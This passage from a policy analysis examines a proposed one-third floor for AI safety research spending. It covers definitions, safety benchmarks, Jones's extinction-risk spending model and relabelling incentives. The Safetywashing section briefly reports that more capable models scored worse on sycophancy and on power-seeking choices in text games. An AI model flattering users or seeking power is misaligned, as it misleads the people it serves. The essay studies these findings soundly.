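There are no solid figures for how much frontier developers spend on safety research. Anthropic has disclosed its total compute bill, but the share spent on research is an outside estimate, and splitting that share between safety and capabilities would take further guesswork.

Estimating spending from Mint's headcount of a few hundred safety workers requires an assumption about what each one costs. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 900, and a researcher costs $0.5 million to $2 million a year including compute, total spending is between $150 million and $1.8 billion. The upper figure equals 14% of what Anthropic alone spent in 2025, which suggests that the industry's safety share is far below a third. But the $2 million is invented, and it could be much too low for a researcher who regularly retrains large models.

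Another approach is to count what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis, did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its author considered the count accurate but doubted that it reflects safety's share of all the companies' research. That doubt seems right, since a company has commercial reasons to publish its safety work and keep its capabilities work secret, which would make safety's share of published research higher than its share of the total.

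Foundations often announce their grants, so outsiders can add them up, but the total depends on whether they include grants for policy advocacy or for training young researchers. Philanthropic money would not count towards the one-third share the scientists proposed, because that share comes out of the payer's own budget. Larger grants would therefore help the field without bringing any developer closer to the minimum.

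### The disputed cases

Training from human feedback is probably the disputed case with the most money at stake. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score well. The same process teaches a chatbot both to write better cover letters and to refuse to help with a poisoning. None of the scientists' three texts mentions it by name, but research on its flaws clearly belongs under their heading of oversight. Using it routinely to finish a product is much harder to justify as safety research.

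Security work can protect a model or protect other people from it. Preventing theft keeps a model from criminals who would remove its safeguards, but it also protects the developer's most valuable property, so the developer would pay for much of this work anyway. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues treated theft prevention as something for governments to require and left it off their research list. The list did include tools for defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but ETO excludes work that uses AI to detect intruders in computer networks. Some projects that count towards the one-third share the scientists proposed could therefore be missing from the statistic they used to argue for it.

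The 2024 list includes reducing bias, and the 2023 paper's "ethical use" would cover it too. Bias testing fits the narrower IDAIS definition less well. Researchers disagree about whether AI safety and AI ethics belong together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,550 papers from both fields and recommended that researchers in them work on shared problems. That may be good advice for researchers, but a single minimum share for both fields would let a funder spend all of it on one.

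Only part of content moderation counts as research. A developer that builds a better filter for dangerous requests is doing research, and making the filter hard to fool is the kind of robustness problem all three texts address. Running the finished filter on every customer's message is a cost of providing the service, so it belongs in neither the safety total nor the research budget.

Both papers include testing for dangerous capabilities, and few people would leave it out. But it can be close to capabilities research. Bengio and colleagues want evaluators to measure general abilities, such as long-term planning, as well as specific ones, such as hacking. A product team will also want to know how well a model plans. Getting a model to show its full ability also means finding out how to get better work from it. The purpose of the test therefore matters, but an accountant can't determine it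 from an invoice for chips.

| Work | Paper of October 2023 | IDAIS statement of October 2023 | *Science* paper of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Research on its flaws | Research on its flaws | Research on its flaws |
| Protecting models from theft | Not among the research problems | Arguable from the Chinese text | A matter for regulation, not research |
| Bias testing | Yes, as ethical use | Doubtful | Yes |
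| Content moderation | Research on filters, probably | Research on resisting malicious users | Research on filters, probably |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Probably | Yes |

These are interpretations of short texts not written as legislation. A funding agency could reasonably disagree with several of these interpretations, especially since both papers end the request with a general reference to safety and ethical use.

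### Using benchmarks to find the boundary

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace this kind of argument with a measurement. They tested whether high scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety-related behaviour) simply reflect a model's general capability. If they do, a developer can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, and the improvement is little evidence of progress in safety research.

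They began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the results on a common scale, they combined them into one capabilities score for each model:

capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are the model's standardised results on the 12 benchmarks. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. Among chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then ranked 26 chat models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse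 on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science (used in oversight research) | 77.7% |
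| Chatbot Arena | Which answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several "safety" tests therefore correlated with general ability as strongly as ordinary capability tests do.

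The result can depend on how researchers score the same property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%, because the Brier score also rewards being right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 90%, and each always states that percentage as its confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a calibration error of zero, but on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). A developer could therefore present a lower Brier score as progress in honesty about uncertainty when the model has only become more accurate.

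This gives some support to people who would not count training from human feedback toward a fixed safety share, because scores on tests of whether users like a model's answers mostly rise with the model's ability. Research on bias and sycophancy has a stronger case for inclusion by the same standard. More capable models were more sycophantic, so waiting for better models looks like a poor way to fix that problem.

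The findings on oversight are less convincing. Ren and colleagues concluded that oversight benchmarks are highly liable to misuse, since GPQA and QuALITY mostly measure ability. But oversight researchers often use hard science questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get the truth out of a model that does. They want to know how much the supervision method helps the person, and a high correlation between GPQA scores and capability doesn't measure that. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations don't isolate this effect. This is a fair criticism of the evaluations, but not a reason to exclude the research from the safety budget.

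The study covered only 26 models, and many of them are related. With so few, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to above 60%. The models, such as Llama-3 70B, date from early 2024, and today's are far more capable.

Later work shows that results from a small panel of models can be badly misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Among seven models, those that refused harmful tasks more reliably seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, so the apparent trade-off disappeared. The three main benchmarks also ranked the 18 models quite differently, so it is doubtful that an agent has a single "safety score" to compare with capability. On one of these benchmarks,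 five models scored below a rule that always gives the same verdict.

Another review of agent research, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), found that capability and safety improvements were only partly correlated. Training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' weaknesses considerably more than greater capability alone would predict. The training result is better evidence for a dedicated budget than a low correlation is, because it concerns the effect of safety work itself.

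People also disagree about what a safety score should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might rate as less safe than GPT-2, released in 2019, simply because it can help design a weapon. If the score measures the harm a system could do, greater capability can lower it even when the developer has done excellent safety research.

Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety as research goals that are measurably separate from general capability progress. A funder could use that definition as a test, which would at least exclude the most obvious cases of a bigger model being presented as a safer one. It would work badly as the only test, because the funder has to approve a project before seeing its results, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. The test would also give no credit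 to a project that makes models both safer and more useful.

### One budget under two definitions

The invented developer from earlier has a research budget of $6 billion. The table starts with work that almost everyone would accept as safety research, then adds one disputed category at a time. The costs are also invented, and include compute.

| Work counted as safety | Cost | Running total | Share of research budget |
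|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, oversight and dangerous-capability testing | $180 million | $180 million | 3.0% |
| Robustness | $170 million | $350 million | 5.8% |
| Bias testing | $50 million | $400 million | 6.7% |
| Protecting models from theft | $100 million | $500 million | 8.3% |
| Building content filters | $100 million | $600 million | 10.0% |
| Training from human feedback | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 30.0% |

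The developer's safety share is 3% on the narrowest definition and 30% on the broadest, even though its actual work is the same. Most of the difference comes from whether training from human feedback counts as safety research, so that is the most important disputed case for a drafter to settle. To reach a one-third share, the company would need to spend another $200 million on safety under the broad definition, or another $1.82 billion under the narrow one, which is about ten times what it now spends by that definition.

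A company may have honest reasons for preferring the broad total, whether or not it also wants to relabel work under a rule. Its engineers may believe, with some justification, that a chatbot is safer if it follows instructions.

### Compute, data centres and the base

The choice of base can change the share almost as much. Suppose that compute makes up $80 million of the $180 million counted under the narrow definition, with the other $100 million going on pay and grants, and $1.3 billion of the $1.8 billion counted under the broad one. Suppose the developer also spends $9 billion this year on building data centres, outside its research budget.

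| Base | Size of the base | Narrow safety share | Broad safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research without compute | $1.2 billion | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Research with compute | $6 billion | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Research with compute, plus data-centre construction | $15 billion | 1.2% | 12.0% |

On the most generous combination, the developer already exceeds a one-third floor. On the least generous, it has barely begun. (The top row leaves compute out of the safety spending as well as out of the base. A careless or clever accountant could leave it in the first and take it out of the second, which would turn the narrow 8.3% into 15%.)

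Leaving compute out makes a safety team look better resourced than it is, because a researcher without chips can't test an idea on a large model. Adding data centre construction would count the same chips twice. A data centre built this year will serve customers and researchers for years, and accountants normally spread its cost over that time as part of the price of compute. Including construction would also treat two developers differently if they did identical research but one rented its chips and the other owned them. The most sensible base for a company is research spending that includes compute but excludes construction, although this depends on an honest division of the chips between research and customers.

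The US National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) divides federal AI spending into "core AI", where AI is the main emphasis, and an "AI crosscut" of projects whose main emphasis lies elsewhere. A weather project that uses machine learning could fall into the crosscut. Including the crosscut raises the total and probably lowers the share spent on safety, since few such projects study the safety of AI itself. The council's summary of agencies' work marks 11 of 21 federal bodies as working on the safety and security of AI systems, but it doesn't show how much each one spent.

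## What economic models say about how much to spend

The scientists who asked for a third of AI research budgets did not derive the figure. An economist would start with the size of the danger and ask how much it is worth paying to reduce it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does this for the possibility that AI causes human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He gives his answer as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, so it needs converting before it can be compared with a share of a research budget.

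### The price of a 1% risk

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

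Jones applies the same $10 million value to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. One per cent of that is $100,000 a person, while US output is about $85,000 a person a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less if money can remove only part of it.

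Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population. Paying at the same rate to avoid a 1% risk would cost about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that it was worth paying 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths. The 4% was also a different kind of cost, because it was mostly lost output and nobody could have spent all of it on research.

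### The model

Jones imagines one person who stands for the whole of society and divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The model has a single period of *T* years, at the end of which humanity either dies out or survives. The person chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + [1 − δ(*x*)] × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that consumption brings during the period, and δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction when society spends *x*. *V* is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety lowers the first term and raises the second. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar does as much good either way:

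*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(*x*) is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar would buy if society spent it on safety. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ(*x*) × [β*V*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)]

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The term in square brackets is the value of remaining life, counted in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01 and the risk about 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. In the January 2025 draft, he called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

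To get beyond this rough estimate, Jones needs to specify how quickly money reduces the risk. He assumes this curve:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

The risk with no spending is δ₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. The parameter α sets how fast spending reduces the removable risk. Jones calculates α as −*T* × ln(1 − ξ), where ξ is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety.

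### A case worked by hand

In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and the period lasts ten years. This makes α equal to −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years lowers it to 122.

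He also assumes that people feel each cut in consumption more sharply as they become poorer, which multiplies the value of safety by (1 − *s*)². The best share then solves:

*e*^(6.93*s*) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − *s*)² = 4.23(1 − *s*)²

The left side rises with spending because the cheap ways to reduce risk run out, while the right side falls because the remaining consumption becomes more valuable. At 10% of GDP, the left side is 2.00 and the right side is 3.43, so society should spend more. At 20%, they are 4.00 and 2.71, so it should spend less. They are equal at 15.8% of GDP a year, and spending that much lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

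Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
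| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective safety spending can raise or lower the best share to spend. At 80% effectiveness, society spends less than in the baseline because the smaller amount already buys most of the available safety.

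Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain value at random from a range, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the remaining runs, fewer than 2% of the total, it was above zero but below 1% of GDP. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best share was still zero in 12.8% of runs.

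These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions Jones tried, not the probability that 1% of GDP is worth spending. Jones gave every value in each range an equal chance of being drawn because nobody knows the true values. Someone who thought the spending was probably ineffective would draw low values more often and find more cases where the best amount to spend is zero.

### A problem with the units

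The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the calculation at the start of the paper. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point. With each life valued at 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only about 0.41 years of consumption. The model treats consumption and income as the same thing, so society would be paying nearly four times what the extra safety is worth.

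The likely cause is a mismatch between years and decades. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the spending in his equation lasts for a ten-year period. A life worth 122 years of consumption is worth 12.2 decades of consumption, so 4.23 becomes 0.423. The left side of the equation is never below 1, so no positive share solves it, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

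The adjustment has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, and Jones says that a risk of 0.1% would call for no spending. The table keeps his other baseline assumptions.

| Extinction risk with no spending | Best share, equation as printed | Best share, units matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0% |
| 2% | 23% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 40% | 16% |

The case for very large spending therefore still holds for people who think the danger is large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His claim that even a 1% risk justifies spending several per cent of GDP looks wrong on his own assumptions about effectiveness. The simulations appear to use the same equation as that claim, so correcting it would lower their averages too. The opening calculation is unaffected because it does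 spread the $100,000 over the years, but it gives only an upper limit.

### How much safety a dollar buys

In Jones's baseline case, spending the first $29 billion, a thousandth of US GDP, lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.00035 percentage points, which is worth less than half of what it costs. The optimal amount to spend in this case is therefore zero, but that result depends on an assumption about how effective the spending is, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

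If $29 billion of well-chosen research could instead remove a tenth of the 1% risk, the benefit would be worth 12% of a year's GDP, more than a hundred times the cost. Both cases use the same initial risk and the same value of life, and differ only in how much the research reduces the risk.

Jones does not measure effectiveness. He writes that an elasticity of at least 0.01 "seems plausible" and tries a wide range of values for the curve. He sets the curve by asking what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, which is also remote from the decisions that budget holders face. No society has spent anything like that on a single research problem, and a guess about the result is little help in judging the next $10 million grant.

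Some evidence, such as the training results for AI agents in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, suggests that safety work changes how models behave. But a lower failure rate on a test does not establish a lower chance of extinction, and that review did not relate the improvement to spending. Hendrycks and colleagues' tractability scores are closer to the input the economic model requires, but nobody has turned those rough judgements into an estimate of risk removed per dollar.

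How much to spend also depends on how the benefit of each extra dollar changes as the budget grows. Jones assumes that the first dollar does the most good. If safety instead depends on a few breakthroughs, small budgets might achieve almost nothing until researchers find one, and spending too little would waste money. If trained researchers are scarce, spending too much would be wasteful, because money above a certain level would mostly raise their salaries.

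### RAND's break-even test

When a programme's effectiveness is unknown, analysts can use a break-even analysis. They take the programme's cost as given, calculate how much harm it would have to prevent to pay for itself, and then ask whether it could plausibly prevent that much.

RAND, a US research organisation, used the method to examine whether a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy could be justified. It considered the question under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

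A programme at least breaks even if the expected loss without it, multiplied by the fraction of that loss it prevents, is at least as large as its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the programme costs $10 billion. That amount can be compared with the losses from everyday failures. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and a 2026 RAND paper cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. AI didn't cause that outage, but a badly behaved AI agent could cause one like it. The thresholds below are calculated from these figures and Jones's, and are not findings of the break-even study.

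| Harm that the programme might prevent | What $10 billion must achieve |
|---|---|
| Outages that cost US firms $5 billion each | Prevent two |
| Deaths, valued at $10 million each | Prevent 1,000 |
| A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster | Remove the whole risk |
| A 1% chance that all Americans die | Lower it by about 0.0003 percentage points |

The last threshold is very low because the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion (340 million lives at $10 million each). Yet $10 billion would still fall short of it on Jones's baseline curve, where it lowers the risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points. Many supporters of safety research would think that curve far too pessimistic about the first $10 billion, and they may be right. The outage threshold is probably more persuasive to a sceptical legislator, since it requires no belief in extinction risk.

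A programme that passes the test isn't necessarily the best use of the money. Half the sum might prevent nearly as much harm, or the same sum might prevent more if the government spent it on protecting power grids. The test also assumes that the harm would have occurred without the programme, which is wrong if developers would have fixed the problem anyway to keep their customers. And the test only shows whether one particular sum is worth spending, so it can support a $10 billion grant without supporting any particular percentage of research budgets.

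### A share that rises with income

In Jones's model, the danger comes once and society chooses a single level of spending. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell instead study a growing economy. As Jones summarises it, they argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them.

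Wealth matters here because extra money adds less to people's lives as they get richer, while staying alive does not lose value. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, but the owner of two cars has more to lose by dying. Jones's formula for satisfaction has this property, and with his figures it makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption for an average American today. If everyone's consumption permanently doubled, a year of life would be worth 10 years of consumption at the new level, and if it quadrupled, 21. A richer society should therefore give up a larger fraction of its income for the same reduction in risk.

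This suggests that faster growth may make humanity safer. Suppose a society faces a 0.2% chance of extinction each year until it is rich enough to eliminate the danger by spending on safety. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%, but if faster growth shortens it to 25 years, the total falls to 4.9%. The advantage disappears if faster growth also doubles the yearly risk, because 25 years at 0.4% also gives a total of 9.5%. That is a serious possibility with AI, because the danger comes from the same technology that drives the growth.

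A fixed percentage that suits one decade may be wrong for the next. A legislature that took the growth argument seriously would set a date to review the share, or a schedule that raises it as income grows. If safety research succeeded, the legislature would also have to lower the share eventually, because less risk would remain.

### From GDP to research budgets

One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. The US government centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Jones's 1% would therefore pay for about 29,000 such centres.

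Comparing the 1% with a one-third floor requires a base amount to calculate from. The table uses two known bases and two hypothetical ones. The Anthropic figure is twice the Tom's Hardware estimate for the first half of 2026 and excludes pay.

| Base, per year | 1% of US GDP as a share of the base | One third of the base as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research and development, $3.3 billion | 8,800% | 0.004% |
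| Anthropic's research compute, about $12 billion | 2,400% | 0.014% |
| Invented national total, $100 billion | 290% | 0.12% |
| Invented national total, $870 billion | 33% | 1% |

A one-third floor would raise 1% of GDP only if the United States spent $870 billion a year on AI research. At $100 billion, it would raise about a ninth as much. So a reader who accepts Jones's printed results should consider a third far too little. A reader who makes the units match and thinks the risk is 1% might conclude that the right amount is nothing, or a small sum spent on unusually effective projects.

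The comparison is a little unfair to the one-third floor, because Jones's spending covers anything that lowers the risk. That includes research, but also stockpiling vaccines against an engineered virus, securing computer networks, and giving up some of the profits from a dangerous model. Much of this would never appear in an AI research budget. AI researchers also probably couldn't spend $290 billion a year usefully, because only a few hundred people now work on making AI systems safe.

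### Why no model yields one third

Jones's equation does not include the size of the AI research budget. The best amount of safety spending depends on the risk, how much of it money can remove, how fast, and how much people value their lives. If developers doubled their research spending and the risk stayed the same, the best amount in dollars would also stay the same, so its share of the budget would halve. In this framework, a constant share makes sense only if worthwhile safety spending grows in proportion to research budgets, a condition on which the scientists' argument about oversight also depends. Jones's paper offers no evidence that it does.

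A different textbook model does produce a constant share. Let *S* be safety spending and *K* capabilities spending, and suppose the research is worth *S*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ to society. The best share for safety is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever the total budget. If a 1% increase in capabilities spending raises the value by twice the percentage that a 1% increase in safety spending does, *b* is twice *a* and the best share is one third. If *a* and *b* are equal, it is one half.

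Someone defending one third would need this kind of model. Oddly, though, it implies that AI research with no safety spending is worth nothing, however harmless the system. The defender would also need estimates of *a* and *b*, and it is hard to see how anyone could get them before the technology has failed or succeeded.

### Objections to pricing extinction

Many readers will dislike putting a dollar value on the end of humanity. Jones would presumably reply that he is pricing a small reduction in risk, as governments do for roads and air pollution, and that someone still has to set the budget even if we refuse to name a price. That defence of the method seems right to me, but there are better objections.

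The $10 million figure comes from choices about risks much smaller than a 1% chance of death. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk cannot necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Jones's full model partly accounts for this, because each dollar given up reduces well-being more as consumption falls. He also tries a value of $5 million, which roughly halves the reported result.

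The calculation uses American incomes, although the danger would fall on everyone. Under its formula, richer people place a higher value on life relative to consumption. A person who consumes half as much as the average American would value a year of life at only 1.75 years of consumption, compared with 4.5 for the average American. Poorer countries would therefore choose to spend a much smaller share of GDP. This difference reflects what people can afford, not whose lives matter more, but it means that a world total based on the American percentage would be too high.

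Jones's baseline deliberately leaves out the trillions of people who might live in the future, an omission to which philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill would object. He wants to find out how much a purely selfish society would spend, and he notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also defend large spending without relying on future generations. Adding one generation the size of today's population nearly doubles his printed share, to 29.5%. With the units matched, it raises the share at a 1% risk from zero to about 2.7%. Adding trillions of people would justify almost any sum, so the answer would depend almost entirely on how much weight they deserve, which economists have no special ability to settle.

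Jones's single decision-maker also has no rivals. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that can each speed up by neglecting safety. They find that both have reason to do so when the gains from finishing first exceed the perceived risks. The best share for society is therefore a poor predictor of what competitors will choose. Jones accepts this and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research, an idea he repeated to Stanford GSB (2026). The revenue would grow with the industry, as spending under a fixed share would, but the government would decide which research to fund.

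Finally, Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever society does, so his decision-maker can pay for safety but cannot slow AI down. He cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delay can be the best policy when a technology's harms are irreversible. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits, and in an earlier paper Jones found that people might accept fairly large risks from AI if it also helped them live longer. A complete model would compare the cost of a year's delay with the cost of the research that would make the delay unnecessary. If delay cost less, the best safety budget could be smaller than Jones's even if the danger were greater than he assumes.

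## How companies and agencies would respond to a required share

A legal floor would set a minimum for the safety share that a developer reports, but the developer would still choose how to reach it. Suppose a developer has a research budget *B* of $10 billion. It initially spends 3% on safety (*S* = $0.3 billion) and, for simplicity, the rest on capabilities (*C* = $9.7 billion), so that *B* = *S* + *C*. If the required share *f* is one third, *S* must be at least *f* × *B*.

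The developer could move money from capabilities to safety. Its budget would stay at $10 billion, safety spending would rise to about $3.33 billion, and capabilities spending would fall by $3.03 billion, or 31%.

It could also leave capabilities alone and add money. This costs more than it first appears, because every dollar added to safety enlarges the base as well. Replacing *B* with *S* + *C* gives *S* = *f*(*S* + *C*), and solving for *S* gives:

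*S* = *fC*/(1 − *f*)

If the developer keeps non-safety spending (*C*) at $9.7 billion, it must raise safety spending to $4.85 billion. It therefore needs another $4.55 billion, which brings its total budget to $14.55 billion.

A company could meet the requirement by relabeling about $3 billion of existing work, such as training from human feedback, as safety research, without changing what its researchers do.

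| | Moving money | Adding money | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual safety research | $3.33 billion | $4.85 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Actual capabilities research | $6.67 billion | $9.70 billion | $9.70 billion |
| Total budget | $10 billion | $14.55 billion | $10 billion |
| Reported safety share | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The reported share is the same in every column, so a regulator can't use it to determine which response the developer chose. Most developers would probably combine responses. They could also reclassify capabilities work as customer service, which would shrink the budget used to calculate the share. Every $3 reclassified this way lowers the required safety spending by $1.

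A public agency has fewer options than a company. It can't add money unless the legislature votes for it, and it has already committed much of its budget to multi-year grants. Suppose an agency spends $800 million a year on AI research, 10% of it on safety, and a quarter of its grants end each year. Even if it gave every new award to safety, it would spend $260 million on safety in the first year, just short of the $267 million needed for a one-third share. The agency would be tempted to reclassify some of its existing grants as safety research.

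### How much relabelling to expect

The best evidence comes from InnoCom, a Chinese tax programme that cut a firm's income tax rate to 15% if it spent at least a set percentage of its sales on research and development. Before 2008 the threshold was 5%, and most domestic firms otherwise paid 33%. The government then lowered the ordinary rate to 25% and set thresholds of 3%, 4% and 6% for large, medium and small firms. A firm just under its threshold could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research spending.

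Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns and found firms crowded just above the thresholds. They estimated that in 2011 the programme raised research spending by 25% at large firms, 17% at medium firms and 10% at small ones. But other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, so firms had probably moved ordinary management costs into the research line. Using a model fitted to the data, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled costs.

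At that rate, $0.81 billion of the hypothetical developer's $3.33 billion would be relabelled work. The remaining $2.53 billion would still be more than eight times what the developer spent before. But a safety floor might well produce more relabelling than InnoCom did, because it would bind every developer it covered, whereas Chinese firms that found InnoCom's threshold too expensive could stay out and pay the ordinary tax rate. Safety research is also harder to distinguish from capabilities research than laboratory work is from personnel work.

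Auditors would also be unable to rely on invoices, one of their usual tools. China's value-added tax left a record of invoices between firms, which made it hard to invent expenses. But a developer's largest safety expense would be compute, and an invoice for chips doesn't show which kind of research they were used for.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a tax break with a qualifying threshold could produce more real research for the same lost tax revenue than a credit open to every firm when relabelling other spending as research was easy. This was because inspectors could concentrate on fewer firms. A required share limited to frontier developers would have the same advantage, since few companies build frontier models. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (October 2026) described a proposal to combine a required percentage with public reporting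 and independent verification. Verification would do little, though, if the definition of safety research were loose enough to cover the developer's existing work.

### Competition and rivals abroad

If auditors can prevent relabelling, competition strongly influences whether a developer moves money from capabilities to safety or adds new money for safety. Moving money would leave the hypothetical developer with $6.67 billion for capabilities. A rival that kept spending $9.7 billion would outspend it by 45%, so the developer would rather add money if investors will provide it. A required share that applies to every rival removes most of that pressure, which was Hinton's argument for making it compulsory.

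In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do so because a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

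The model gives more reason for hope about foreign rivals than the 45% gap does. In the model, if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors slow down too. A national floor with public audits would be more credible than a company's promise, so it could also slow developers outside the law's jurisdiction. But a government that wants AI for its military may not behave like a firm in the model, and a floor would not commit developers to a slower, safer approach if they met it by relabelling existing research as safety work.

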